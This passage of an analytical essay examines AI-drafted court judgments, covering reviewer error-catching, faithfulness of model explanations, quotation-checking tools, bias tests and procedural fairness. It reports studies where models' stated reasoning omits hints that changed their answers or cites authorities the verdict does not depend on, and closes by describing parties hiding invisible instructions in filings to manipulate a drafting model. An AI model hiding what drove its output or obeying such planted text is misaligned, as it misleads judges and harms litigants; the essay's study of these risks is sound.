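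Full drafts may influence judges more than scores do. A judge who distrusts a score can ignore it, but one who rejects a draft has to write a replacement. A judge may also resist a score because it conflicts with her settled views on leniency, whereas few judges have strong views about details in a draft such as the date of a credit card payment.

A draft also covers more of the decision than a score does, so one wrong fact can shape both the result and the reasons. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that scores may have achieved so little partly because a single number gives judges little to work with. If so, richer output could help judges more when it is right but might also mislead them more when it is wrong.

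However, a draft is easier to check than a risk score. A reviewer can look at the account statement to see when the man last paid and correct the draft with confidence, but no document in the file shows whether a defendant's true risk is 30% or 40%. Because drafts are also harder to ignore than scores, the research on scores can't settle whether judges would rely too much on drafts.

### The missing measurement in live cases

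None of these trials measures how often judges catch a materially wrong AI draft in live cases. In Los Angeles, the researchers knew which recommendations were wrong, but the reviewers were students and their answers did not affect real cases. In Pakistan, the judges used the chatbot in real work, but the researchers had no record of which answers were wrong or whether the judges noticed. The highlighting experiment left out faulty summaries, and the field trial of risk scores involved no drafts. The share of wrong drafts that a reviewer corrects, *c* in the earlier model, is therefore unknown for judges who sign AI-drafted decisions.

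A court could estimate, without planting errors, how often judges correct mistakes in AI drafts. It would keep each AI draft with the signed judgment and draw a random sample of cases. Independent reviewers would then work out the correct result from the case file, without seeing the draft or the judgment. Comparing their answers with the drafts would show how many drafts were wrong, and comparing them with the judgments would show how many of those errors the judges had corrected and how many new ones they had introduced.

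If 4% of drafts were seriously wrong, the court would need about 1,250 cases to find 50 of them. Three reviewers per case, each taking the 14.1 minutes that the Los Angeles research assistants needed, would spend roughly 880 hours in total. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court on the long-term effects of their tool. That study could provide a first estimate for recommendations if the court records each of the tool's proposals and what each reviewer did with it.

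## Explaining the draft and giving reasons for the decision

Even a correct judgment has to tell the losing party why they lost. When a language model wrote the draft, "explanation" can mean any of these:

- **The cause of the output.** This is whatever led the model to produce the text, including the scanned page, the passages that the software retrieved, the instructions and the calculations inside the model.
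- **The reasons in the draft.** These are the grounds of fact and law that the text offers for the result.
- **The reasons the judge adopts.** These are the grounds that become hers when she signs the judgment.

In the debt claim, the date is wrong because the recognition software read 2020 as 2021. According to the draft, the claim is in time because the man last paid on 14 March 2021 and the company sued within four years. If the judge signs the draft, she adopts those reasons, although she may not know about the misreading.

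A draft's reasons can justify a judgment even if nobody knows what led the model to write them. Suppose the last payment really was in March 2021, so the draft's reasons are true. The model may have concluded that the claim was in time because of the account statement, the company's assurance, or the fact that most debt claims in its training data were in time. The text doesn't show which, but the reasons support the judgment in every case.

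Conversely, explaining a draft does not always justify the decision. In the original claim, a technician can show where "2021" came from by comparing the scan with the recognised text. That fully explains the error, but it gives the court no ground for a judgment against a man who last paid in 2020.

A technique that correctly identifies what influenced a model's output may still produce nothing that a lawyer would accept as a reason. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), researchers used software to extract the text behind a model's classification of European Court of Human Rights cases, and legal experts disagreed with the results. The sample had only 30 documents, so the finding is tentative.

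### Whether a model's stated reasoning matches its process

Faithfulness is how far a stated explanation matches the process that produced the output. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation seems to a reader. A draft's explanation can be plausible without being faithful. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that such an explanation can look principled in a legal setting while concealing biased or arbitrary patterns.

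Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing the question or the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reviews earlier tests of this kind. In some, researchers suggested a wrong answer in the question, and the model's answer moved towards it, but the stated reasoning didn't reflect the suggestion. In others, they asked for an answer without reasoning or replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stayed the same, the model may not have needed the reasoning to reach it.

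Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, acknowledge hints that change their answers. Each of 12 models answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and six times with different hints that suggested an answer, giving 41,832 answers in total. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the rate at which the working acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The rate was 53.9% for hints that played on a model's tendency to agree with the user.

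A judge gives the model a hint of that kind if she tells it that she is inclined to rule for the company. The model may then write reasons about payment dates and sworn declarations that never mention her remark.

A reviewer who sees only the finished draft may be worse placed than one who also sees the model's working. In Young's keyword search, about 87.5% of the working texts acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion paper, treats this gap as a sign that models' working and answers diverge on a large scale. Keyword searches are crude, though, because a text can mention a hint without stating that it affected the answer. Young also reports that three ways of scoring the same cases gave faithfulness rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The questions came from academic tests, which did not involve reading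 a case file.

In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested seven freely available models on legal tasks and told each one to name the legal authority it relied on. One task used the facts of 30 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The researchers asked the models whether those facts violated Article 8 of the European Convention, which protects private and family life, and then whether they violated Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. Across all the tasks, the models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their outputs. But on the human rights cases, their verdicts changed when the article changed only 31.0% to 58.6% of the time.

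An unchanged verdict may be right, since the same facts can violate neither article. Sadhu and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where the correct answers differed. On a task about confidentiality agreements, each model had 12 such cases, and the six models changed their verdicts in 50.0% to 66.7% of them. They conclude that naming an authority is poor evidence that the verdict depends on it.

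Some of this may be ordinary error. A model could apply each contract clause but answer only 70% of questions correctly. If its errors on the two questions were independent, it would give two different verdicts in 58% of cases (0.7² + 0.3²), when it got both right or both wrong. That is in the middle of the range the researchers found, and 70% is within the range of the models' accuracy on the whole contract task (57.7% to 76.7%). The test therefore can't distinguish a model that ignores a clause from one that misapplies it. The samples were also small, and on the human rights cases, rewording the question without changing its meaning altered 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts.

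In another task, the researchers replaced the name of a cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and left the surrounding text alone. The models then chose a different legal holding in at most 21.7% of cases. This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness, because the surrounding text may contain everything a reader needs to choose correctly. But all these results show why a judge has to apply the rule to the facts herself, since a correct citation in a draft doesn't mean the outcome follows from it.

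A model's stated reasoning can still be useful evidence about the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations help to predict what they will do. In a dataset about income, the study found no sign that the explanations systematically hid the influence of race, sex or age, though they were more often misleading about education. A court could learn something from a model's explanation, but it would have to check how reliable such explanations are for the particular tool and task. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) notes that legal language models remain sensitive to attributes that should make no difference to a case, and the written reasons might not mention them.

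### The objection that judges rationalise too

Human judges may not know, or may not admit, why they decided as they did. Zerilli and colleagues built an argument on this in 2019, which Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) set out in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*. Upbringing and mood can shape a judge's decision, yet her judgment won't mention them. The parties cannot inspect her mind, so they contest the facts and reasons she put in writing. If the law accepts those reasons without proof that they caused the decision, it applies a double standard when it demands such proof from a machine. The argument is especially strong for courts, because statutes, precedents and rules of evidence constrain a judge's stated reasons more tightly than almost any other official's.

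The objection is right that reasons are meant to justify a decision. A judge in a bad mood who finds a claim out of time has still given a good judgment if the claim is in fact out of time. Similarly, an unfaithful draft can contain sound reasons.

But the cause of a decision sometimes matters in law. A judge who owns shares in the debt buyer should not hear the claim, however good her reasons would be, because the parties could never be sure what had influenced her. Researchers can also test a model in ways they cannot test a judge, such as giving it the same file a hundred times with one detail changed. Where such tests are possible, it may be fair to hold a model to a higher standard than a judge.

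A better reply is that a judge commits herself to the reasons she gives. People can question her about them, she has to respect them in later cases, and a higher court can reverse her if they are wrong. This is true even if the reasons don't accurately describe how she reached her decision. Suppose she refuses judgment because the company's own summary is not enough to prove the last payment. When the next company relies on a similar summary, she must refuse again or explain why that case is different.

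Adopting a draft's reasons preserves some of these functions better than others. It best preserves the possibility of reversal, because an appeal court can compare the signed text with the file and the law regardless of who wrote the text.

Questioning the judge works only if she knows the case. If a higher court sends the debt claim back and asks why it was in time, a judge who opened the account statement can answer, but one who read only the draft would have to start her review then.

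Consistency between judgments is especially easy to lose. A judge who signs hundreds of drafts may not know what principles she has adopted in them. The model might accept a company's summary in one claim and reject it in another, even though each judgment would look reasonable on its own. A court could search its judgments for such conflicts, but a judge who wrote her own reasons would be more likely to notice them as she worked.

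The objection therefore holds for a judge who has tested the draft's reasons and would defend them as her own, but it does not support nominal review.

### Checking a draft through quotations

Reviewers can check a draft's reasons against the file without knowing how the model reached them. Worledge and colleagues designed their Los Angeles tool for this kind of check, and it made law students faster and more accurate. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which free-form explanations led people to rely more on wrong recommendations, and other research in which explanations that helped people verify the evidence reduced that reliance.

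For each part of a legal requirement, the tool works as follows:

1. Software converts the documents to text and stores them page by page.
2. A search retrieves the four or ten pages that best match a prepared query.
3. A language model extracts quotations and tables from those pages.
4. A matching program looks for each extract in the file. It replaces each one it finds with text copied directly from the file and discards the rest.
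5. The language model receives the surviving extracts and writes "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation that cites them.

The model selects quotations before writing its recommendation because it could otherwise select them to fit a recommendation it had already written. Matching the quotations against the source should also catch any that are invented. The reviewer can open the original page, with the cited passage highlighted where possible, and check whether the context changes the passage's meaning and whether the passage supports the recommendation.

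In this design, the model's final step uses only the extracts and the information that earlier steps identified, so a page that contributed to neither can't have influenced the recommendation. The design doesn't show how the model weighed the extracts.

A matched quotation proves only that the words are in the file. In one example from the research, the tool quotes the company's complaint as its source for the date of the last payment. The quotation shows that the company alleged the date, but the tool has to check separately whether sworn evidence supports it.

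The matching step can't catch a year misread from a scan either, because the program searches only the recognised text. The reviewer still has to check the page image.

The most serious gap is evidence the tool's searches miss. A search that returns four pages of a 55-page file covers about 7% of it, and one that returns ten covers about 18%. The tool runs many searches, which together cover more, and Worledge and colleagues say the searches rarely missed relevant pages in the 20 cases used for development. But each query concerns a known requirement, so none would look for the man's letter to the court, and the tool could not quote the letter unless a search happened to return it.

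Missed pages also affect the parties differently. If the search misses a page that supports the company, the tool will probably report that a requirement is not satisfied, and the reviewer can look for the page. If it misses a page that helps the man, the tool may report "satisfied" with accurate quotations from the company's documents, and the reviewer has no reason to look further. A court could reduce this risk by having the software list every page that no search returned. The reviewer could then skim those pages, and in the debt claim she would find the letter.

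### Legal duties to explain

If the debt claim came before a court in the European Union, the man might have rights to an explanation under three instruments.

The oldest is Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial. Metikoš and van Domselaar explain that this includes a right to a reasoned judgment. At the end of 2025, they knew of no case law on how this right applies to judges who use AI. The requirement concerns the reasons the judge adopts, so a well-reasoned draft that she never checked might appear to meet it.

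Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people access to information about the logic of automated decisions that affect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this article in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment rated their credit as too poor. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must allow the person to understand and challenge the decision. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* adds that the company must explain the procedure and principles it applied but need not disclose the algorithm. If the explanation would reveal trade secrets, the judgment provides for the information to be examined in private.

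This right is limited to solely automated decisions, so Metikoš and van Domselaar think it would apply to "robot judges" but not to the assistive tools that courts mostly use. That is the natural reading if a judge really decides. But if she signs almost everything the tool produces, the man can use the reasoning in *SCHUFA* to argue that the draft was the real decision and that he is entitled to an explanation of it.

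Article 86 of the EU AI Act fits assisted judging better. It lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision (activeMind.legal, *Article 86*). The decision must be based on output from a high-risk system, such as a tool that drafts judgments, and have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The person must also believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, notes that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives a starting date of 2 August 2026, but that copy predates the Digital Omnibus, which postponed other duties for high-risk systems to December 2027.

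Under Article 86, the court might tell the man that a model drafted the judgment from the complaint, the declaration and the account statement, and that a judge reviewed it. It would then give the main elements of the decision, including a last payment on 14 March 2021. That could be enough for him to spot the mistake. The article doesn't expressly require a faithful account of the model's internal process. It also helps only people who know there is something to ask about. Whether courts must tell the parties that they used AI is a separate question.

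### Explanations that let people contest a decision

Metikoš and van Domselaar base these rights on the ability to contest a decision. They point out that the Court of Justice called this the main purpose of the GDPR right, and that a recital to the AI Act describes an explanation as a basis for exercising one's rights. But neither law makes clear why people should be able to contest AI output, and the reason affects what they need to be told.

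Economic theories of procedure hold that the aim is to reduce errors at a reasonable cost. On this view, a court should explain its use of AI only when the benefit exceeds the expense, so a small debt case might not qualify. Ronald Dworkin's theory holds that a person with the law on his side is entitled to win even if society would gain more from his defeat. A litigant would therefore need an explanation specific enough to expose an error in his own case, however small the sum. Dworkin nevertheless accepted that society may limit what it spends on accuracy.

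In dignity-based theories, participation matters even when it does not change the outcome, so plausible reasons may be enough if the litigant can debate them as he would a human judge's. Critics reply that a plausible explanation could then legitimise a biased system. Metikoš and van Domselaar favour a relational theory, under which a procedure should treat people as equals and give them a voice they can use in practice.

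A general description of the tool would not help the man much. ADELE, a pilot system for Italian and Bulgarian judges, can predict the outcome of cases but can't explain how it reached a particular prediction, so it gives users a general description instead. From a description like that, the man might learn how a drafting tool works or how often it errs, but not why it concluded that his claim was in time. To learn that, he needs the date and the page it came from.

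He doesn't need to know how the model computed the date. He can challenge the judgment by proving that he last paid in 2020, because the judgment depends on the draft's reasons once the judge has adopted them. Someone who receives only a score is in a different position, because a plausible but unfaithful explanation might cite a factor that barely affected the score, and disproving it would achieve nothing. Faithfulness also matters to a court that wants to know whether the software has misread dates in other files. Experts are better placed to investigate that, since few litigants or their lawyers could audit a model. Legal scholars call the assumption that litigants can do so the "transparency fallacy".

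Reasons also have to be complete enough to act on. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) gives the example of a family refused US public housing because its assets exceed the limit. The explanation is true, but the family also owns a suitable home, which disqualifies it on its own. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, it will be refused again.

A refusal can rest on several independent grounds, each a set of facts. Changing the facts that the explanation cites and the person is able to change can reverse the decision if and only if those facts include at least one from every ground. The family was refused on two grounds, its assets and its home. If the explanation cites only the assets, nothing the family does about them will reverse the decision, because the second ground remains.

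Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on simplified rules for US benefits and for access to computer systems. When a refusal had several grounds, 37% of the explanations that stated one true ground in full were inadequate, because a person who acted on them would still have been refused. The most capable models gave a usable explanation in 92% to 99% of refusals with several grounds, but the weakest of these models did so in only 76% of refusals with four or more. Asking for every applicable rule helped all the open models that had room to improve.

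Checking whether the stated reasons were true did almost nothing to find the faulty explanations. Language models that graded these explanations for correctness gave 84% to 89% of them high marks. The best of these graders did detect the problem when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. A judge reviewing a draft refusal could ask the same question. If the draft refuses a debt buyer judgment only because the buyer's declaration is unsigned, she should check whether the claim is also out of time. Otherwise the buyer may correct the declaration and return with a claim that could never succeed.

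The contestation account offers least to people who never respond to a claim. But if the man eventually took the judgment to a legal aid lawyer, the payment date and the page it came from would at least let the lawyer open the statement and find the mistake.

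## Bias in drafts and in the people who review them

Bias is usually a pattern across many cases. A lawyer who checks one man's judgment against the account statement can find a wrong year, but that file won't show whether the court's software gets dates wrong more often for people from the man's neighbourhood.

Drafts can be unfair in several ways. They can treat like cases differently, for example by refusing one late claim and granting another because the defendants' names suggest different ethnic origins. They can have different error rates for different groups, for example by wrongly favouring the company in 6% of cases against one group and 3% of cases against another. Their wording can also be slanted against a party. "The defendant ignored the claim" and "the court received no answer" can describe the same file, but the first suggests that the defendant chose not to respond, when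 he may never have received the papers.

A court's error rates can differ between groups even if its software treats like cases alike. Suppose the software misreads faded scans equally often whoever the defendant is, but a debt buyer whose records are full of faded scans mostly sues people in one immigrant community. That community will suffer more errors.

### How bias enters a draft

A language model learns its wording from vast amounts of text. If that text more often describes people from certain places as unreliable, the model may do the same in a draft. This is a likely source of slanted descriptions, which a reviewer who checks only facts will miss because every fact may be right.

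Past judgments are another source of bias, particularly if developers use them as examples of correct decisions. Worledge and colleagues avoided this in Los Angeles by comparing their tool with fresh assessments by trained law students instead of the court's hurried decisions. The court had granted default judgment in every case they studied, so a tool that approved every claim would have matched its record.

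Deleting sensitive details from the data doesn't eliminate bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that apparently harmless facts, such as age or postcode, can be correlated with ethnicity. American risk scores don't use race, but they usually use age, and Black defendants in US criminal data tend to be younger than white ones. Leaving out a characteristic can also harm the people the omission was meant to protect. A score that ignores gender may overstate women's risk of reoffending, because it treats them like men. In debt cases, the software can't ignore the address, because the court has to check that the company has evidence for it.

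Retrieving old opinions can bring old attitudes into a new draft. The chatbot that Mehmood and colleagues built for Pakistani judges searches 943 statutes and 128,292 judicial opinions from 1900 to 2024. It ranks passages by keywords and gives the ten best matches to the model. A judge who asks about a wife who "deserted" her husband may therefore get different precedents from one who asks about a wife who "left" him, and the precedents retrieved for "deserted" may be harsher toward her.

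The Pakistani chatbot adds standing instructions to what the judge writes, and judges can't see or edit them. Under these instructions, which the researchers have published, the model should help the judge, rely on Pakistani law and cite only the cases supplied to it. They don't favour either party. But if a court buys a commercial product and can't read its instructions, it can't rule out that they favour one side.

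### Why reviewing one case at a time misses a disparity

Suppose drafts wrongly favour the company in 6% of cases against group A and 3% of cases against group B. A judge reviews 20 cases from each group. On average, her files contain 1.2 errors against group A and 0.6 against group B, too few for her to notice a pattern.

Chance can easily hide or reverse the difference. Her 40 files have a 16% probability of containing no such errors, and a 49% probability of containing at least as many errors against group B as against group A. So even a judge who caught every error would often have no reason to suspect that the software was harder on group A.

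The reviewer also sees each error on its own. If she opens the account statement and corrects the year, she has dealt with that case properly. To detect whether the software treats like cases differently, she would need to see what it would have written about the same file with another name on it, and no real file contains that. She is more likely to notice a slanted phrase such as "ignored the claim", but she could not tell from one draft whether the software uses that phrase equally often about everyone.

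Careful review reduces the harm but may leave the disparity between groups in place. If a reviewer catches half of the errors in both groups, the rate of wrongful losses falls from 6% to 3% in group A and from 3% to 1.5% in the other group. Members of group A are still twice as likely to lose wrongly.

### The name test in Los Angeles

A name-substitution test provides a comparison that real files lack, because it changes the defendant's name and nothing else. Worledge and colleagues ran each of 155 debt cases through their tool eight times, replacing the defendant's name on every page with one that people commonly associate with Asian, Black, Hispanic or white women or men. They then compared how accurately the tool assessed the legal requirements under the different names.

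The largest average difference between any two groups was between women and men, at 0.0076, or about three quarters of a percentage point. A small difference in a sample doesn't prove that the true difference is small, so the researchers also ran an equivalence test to check whether the data were inconsistent with a gap larger than their chosen limit of two percentage points. Every comparison passed the test.

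Given the test results, changing the name alone probably doesn't have a large effect on the tool's average accuracy. The researchers offer a plausible explanation. The tool answers narrow factual questions and has to support its answers with quotations from the file, which leaves less room for bias than an open request for an opinion.

But an average can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose the tool wrongly approved the payment date for 6% of one group and 3% of another, and was equally accurate for both groups on the other six requirements. Averaged over all seven, the difference would be 0.4 points, well inside the two-point limit, so the groups would count as equivalent even though the tool wrongly approved the date twice as often for one of them.

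Accuracy also combines missed defects, which harm defendants, with false alarms, which harm companies. A tool could be equally accurate for both groups, making ten mistakes per hundred checks in each, but mostly miss defects in one and mostly raise false alarms in the other. Its mistakes would then mainly harm defendants in the first group and companies in the second.

The files also contain clues to identity other than names. All eight versions of a case had the same address and the same purchases on the account statement. If the tool treated people from one district worse, it would have done so in all eight versions, so the comparison would have shown no difference. Worledge and colleagues say that future research should examine addresses and transaction patterns. A court could test addresses in the same way, but it would have to change them consistently throughout the file. Otherwise,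 the tool might report a mismatch created by the test.

The researchers tested the tool without a human reviewer, so the test did not measure bias in the review itself. Court staff also see the defendant's name, and may check one person's file more carefully than another's. The tool ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, so a court that switched to a different model would need to repeat even the part of the test that came out well.

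### Slanted language in Pakistani judgments

In the Pakistan trial, Mehmood and colleagues looked for bias in judges' own writing. They had reason to expect either more or less of it, since language models can reproduce prejudice but also tend to be relatively progressive on social questions. They had another model, GPT-5-mini, score 4,252 opinions from 0 (no bias) to 3 (strong bias) on two scales. One scale measured reasoning that was hostile to women or endorsed conservative gender norms, and the other measured appeals to Islamic legal or moral authority beyond what the case required. They told the model to quote the language behind each score and not to assume bias from the type of case.

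Giving judges the chatbot, with or without the targeted training, had no statistically significant effect on either scale. However, the margins of error were wide enough to include both an increase and a decrease in bias, so the chatbot may still have changed judges' language.

Averaging each judge's scores over all the opinions from after the training may also have hidden an effect, because gender was relevant in only about 39% of opinions and Muslim identity in about 32%. If the chatbot had raised the gender score by one point in every opinion where gender was relevant, the overall average would have risen by only about 0.4.

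The judges had submitted these opinions as coursework, so they may have chosen or edited them with their instructors in mind. The scoring model may also miss some kinds of slant, particularly those it shares with the chatbot, since OpenAI made both underlying models. The two Pakistani lawyers' comparison of opinions for quality offers some support for using a model to judge writing, but judging quality is different from detecting bias.

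A biased decision can be politely worded. For example, a judge could award too little maintenance to every divorced woman without ever writing a disrespectful sentence. Mehmood and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out all forms of bias in decisions. Finding bias like this judge's would require comparing each award with what the evidence in the case supported.

### Reviewers who correct selectively

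Human review can make a disparity worse while reducing the number of errors. Suppose the drafts err against 6% of group A and 3% of group B, and the reviewer sympathises more with group B. She catches 60% of the errors against group B but only 20% of those against group A. The final error rates are 4.8% for group A and 1.2% for group B. If the groups are the same size, review has cut the overall rate from 4.5% to 3%, but members of group A have gone from twice as likely as members of group B to lose wrongly to four times as likely.

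*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a large experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on how people correct fair and unfair AI advice. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers and play a game in which they could return borrowed money. They then trained AI systems to predict from people's personal characteristics how well they would do. The "generic" systems used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less so. The "fair" systems used neither.

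In 2023, the researchers had 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking choose between pairs of these people 12 times each, as if hiring them or lending them money. The professionals were randomly given no AI, the fair AI or the generic AI, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

Participants without AI advice favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, the bias against men disappeared, but the bias against Italians remained. With the generic AI, participants discriminated against women and Italians. The advice changed whom people discriminated against, although they followed it only loosely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

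Participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. This is discouraging for rules that depend on making reviewers aware of a system's faults. In later interviews, some of the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer advice on when to overrule a system.

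Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences. But those preferences influenced choices about as much with the AI as without it. The experiment therefore shows that human oversight let existing prejudices back into the decision, but it does not show that the AI strengthened them. This matters to a court deciding whether to adopt a tool, because judges working without one have prejudices too.

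Other research suggests that AI can increase disparities. Green and Chen gave people pretrial case files with or without a risk score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it increased racial disparity. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) argues more generally that fairness depends on the algorithm, on who has the power to decide, and on that person's beliefs, incentives and existing bias. A court therefore can't assume that its judgments will be fair because it uses a fair tool.

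Judges may behave differently from recruiters and lenders. They have to give legal reasons, and they don't usually choose between two people whose gender and nationality appear side by side on a screen. In a debt claim, a reviewer who opens every account statement has little opportunity to favour anyone. The risk of favouritism is greater if she has time to open only some of them, because she then has to choose whose statements to check.

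### Consistency and discretion

Software might reduce one kind of unfairness by deciding similar cases more consistently than judges do. Two experiments compare models directly with judges, but the models decided alone, so the results concern what a model might propose in a draft, not what a judge would do with it.

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The appeal came from a war crimes case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). It had four versions, in which the defendant appeared either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it.

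Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, while sympathy did not. The federal judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students in the same experiment had decided much as the model did. The researchers tried various instructions to make the model decide more like the judges, with little success.

On one reading, the model did better, because a defendant's likeability should not determine whether an appeal succeeds. Sympathy can also introduce group bias if judges sympathise more easily with people like themselves. But Posner and Saran consider it a strength that judges can depart from a rule when following it would have a bad result. They also argue that the model's similarity to students counts against it, unless students are better judges than professionals. Norton (2025), a US bankruptcy judge, highlights both arguments.

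The comparison with students is limited evidence because the experiment can't distinguish between two explanations for the difference. Judges may have learned from experience when a rule produces injustice, but they may also have grown used to having their way. Professionals can also be worse than students at ignoring an irrelevant detail and still be better judges overall.

Whether consistency is desirable depends on the legal question. A four-year limit applies however pleasant or unpleasant the defendant is, and the man in the debt claim needs a court that applies it strictly. If he later asks the court to set the judgment aside, the court may have to weigh why he never answered and how long he waited, and a rigid approach could then be unjust. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and newer models may respond differently to sympathy or to instructions.

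The second comparison, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), concerns sentencing. The researchers gave two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, to 123 retired judges and to models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study suggests that properly prompted models can therefore sentence more accurately.

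That conclusion doesn't follow. The study acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence and uses the average as a minimal standard instead. The average is a good guide to the correct sentence if judges make independent mistakes that fall equally on both sides of it, but a poor one if they share a tendency to be too harsh or too lenient.

Suppose the right sentence is six years, and five judges impose seven, eight, nine, ten and eleven years. A model that always gives nine years matches the judges' average but is three years too harsh. The judge who chose seven came closest to the right sentence, but she and the judge who chose eleven are the furthest from the average.

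A model can also score well on this measure by staying near the middle. A program that answered "nine years" without reading the file would score better than every judge except the one who also chose nine. Equal treatment depends as much on distinguishing properly between different offenders as on giving the same sentence for the same crime, and two cases can't show whether a model would do that across a hundred offenders. If judges have been too harsh towards one group for decades, a model that reproduces their average will repeat the injustice with less variation.

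A reviewer can check a payment date against an account statement, but no document in a case file shows what the right criminal sentence is. Researchers can still test whether changing the defendant's name changes the sentence, but this only shows whether defendants are treated equally, not whether the sentence is right.

### What a court would have to measure

To detect a disparity, a court has to count wrong results by group, separating those that harm defendants from those that harm claimants. It needs these counts for both the AI drafts and the signed judgments. If only the drafts are unequal, reviewers are correcting the disparity. If the judgments are more unequal than the drafts, reviewers are adding to the disparity, and a record of which drafts they changed would help show how.

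Detecting a difference between groups takes far more cases than one judge sees. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 6% and 3% at the usual standard of statistical significance, a court would need about 750 cases from each group. Los Angeles has enough debt cases, but having three independent reviewers check each sampled case at the pace of the earlier audit there would take roughly 1,060 hours. A small court might need to use several years of cases or combine its data with other courts'.

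A court may also not know which group each defendant belongs to, because debt files don't usually state ethnicity. Guessing it from a name misclassifies some people, which tends to make a real difference between groups look smaller. Comparing neighbourhoods is easier because every file has an address. It would also reveal problems that a name test misses, though it can't show whether the address itself or something else about the cases caused them.

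Someone also has to decide what counts as fair. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the people who oversee an AI system are bound by its provider's interpretation of fairness, and the EU AI Act leaves this uncertain. A provider might aim for equal accuracy, while a court cares more about equal protection from wrongful judgments.

The provider can run substitution tests before it sells a tool, but usually can't see what judges do with the drafts. The court has both the drafts and the judgments, so it is best placed to compare them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a person who sets a system's objectives and reviews its overall performance as "over the loop", a different job from approving each decision. A presiding judge or a judicial council could take on this oversight role, with a statistician's help.

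The results could go to the judges themselves. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends monitoring outcomes continuously and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. But a single judge will often have decided too few cases for the figures to mean much, and publishing them could pressure the judge to decide cases a particular way.

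A court that audits itself also has a reason to overlook embarrassing findings. Equality bodies, independent institutions that help victims of discrimination and carry out research, could provide an outside check. In WIDE+'s *Refining regulation, policy and governance for more effective mitigation of intersectional discrimination* (2025), an officer of the equality bodies' European network describes their role in monitoring discrimination from the use of AI systems, mainly in hiring. To do this for courts, they would need access to AI drafts as well as judgments. They could protect judges' independence by examining only closed cases and reporting results for whole courts.

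## The right to be heard and to know that AI was used

A court could remove every disparity between groups and still treat one litigant unfairly. Procedural fairness concerns how a court reaches a decision, apart from whether the decision is right. Suppose the man in the debt claim misremembers when he last paid. His letter says he stopped in early 2020, but his last payment was in March 2021. The AI draft omits the letter, and the judge signs without opening the file. The result is right because the company had a good claim, but nobody with power to decide the case considered what he said. A fair procedure can also produce a wrong result, as when a judge listens carefully to both sides but misreads a blurred digit.

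*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) describes two legal philosophers' reasons why the process matters even when the result is right. Lon Fuller thought that adjudication differs from other ways of ordering society because the people affected take part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. If their participation means nothing, the process is no longer adjudication in the full sense. Jeremy Waldron argued that legal procedures show people respect by treating them as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. Hearing both sides also has a practical purpose, because usually nobody knows the right answer in advance and this is how a court finds it.

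### Consideration, impartiality and a chance to answer

A fair procedure requires the adjudicator to consider each party's case. A judge who reads an AI draft instead of the file considers only what the model put in the draft. Human review restores this part of fairness only if someone reads what the parties themselves submitted.

The same risk arises before drafting. Metikoš and van Domselaar describe INACIA, a Brazilian system in which a language model labels cases "grounded in law", "not grounded in law" or "inconclusive" and gives reasons. If a judge spends less time on cases labelled "not grounded in law", the people who brought them may lose much of their chance to be heard before the judge starts reading.

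An adjudicator must also be impartial. A judge with no stake in a case can still sign a text that favours one side, and a party may have caused this deliberately. CEPEJ warns courts that parties may hide instructions in documents, for example as invisible text, to manipulate an AI system that reads them. The company supplied nearly every page in the debt claim, and a debt buyer that files thousands of claims from one template could put the same hidden line in all of them. A judge who opened the account statement would see the true date, but she would not see the hidden line or know what it had led the model to leave out. Software could catch some of these attempts by comparing the text the model received with the text visible on the page.

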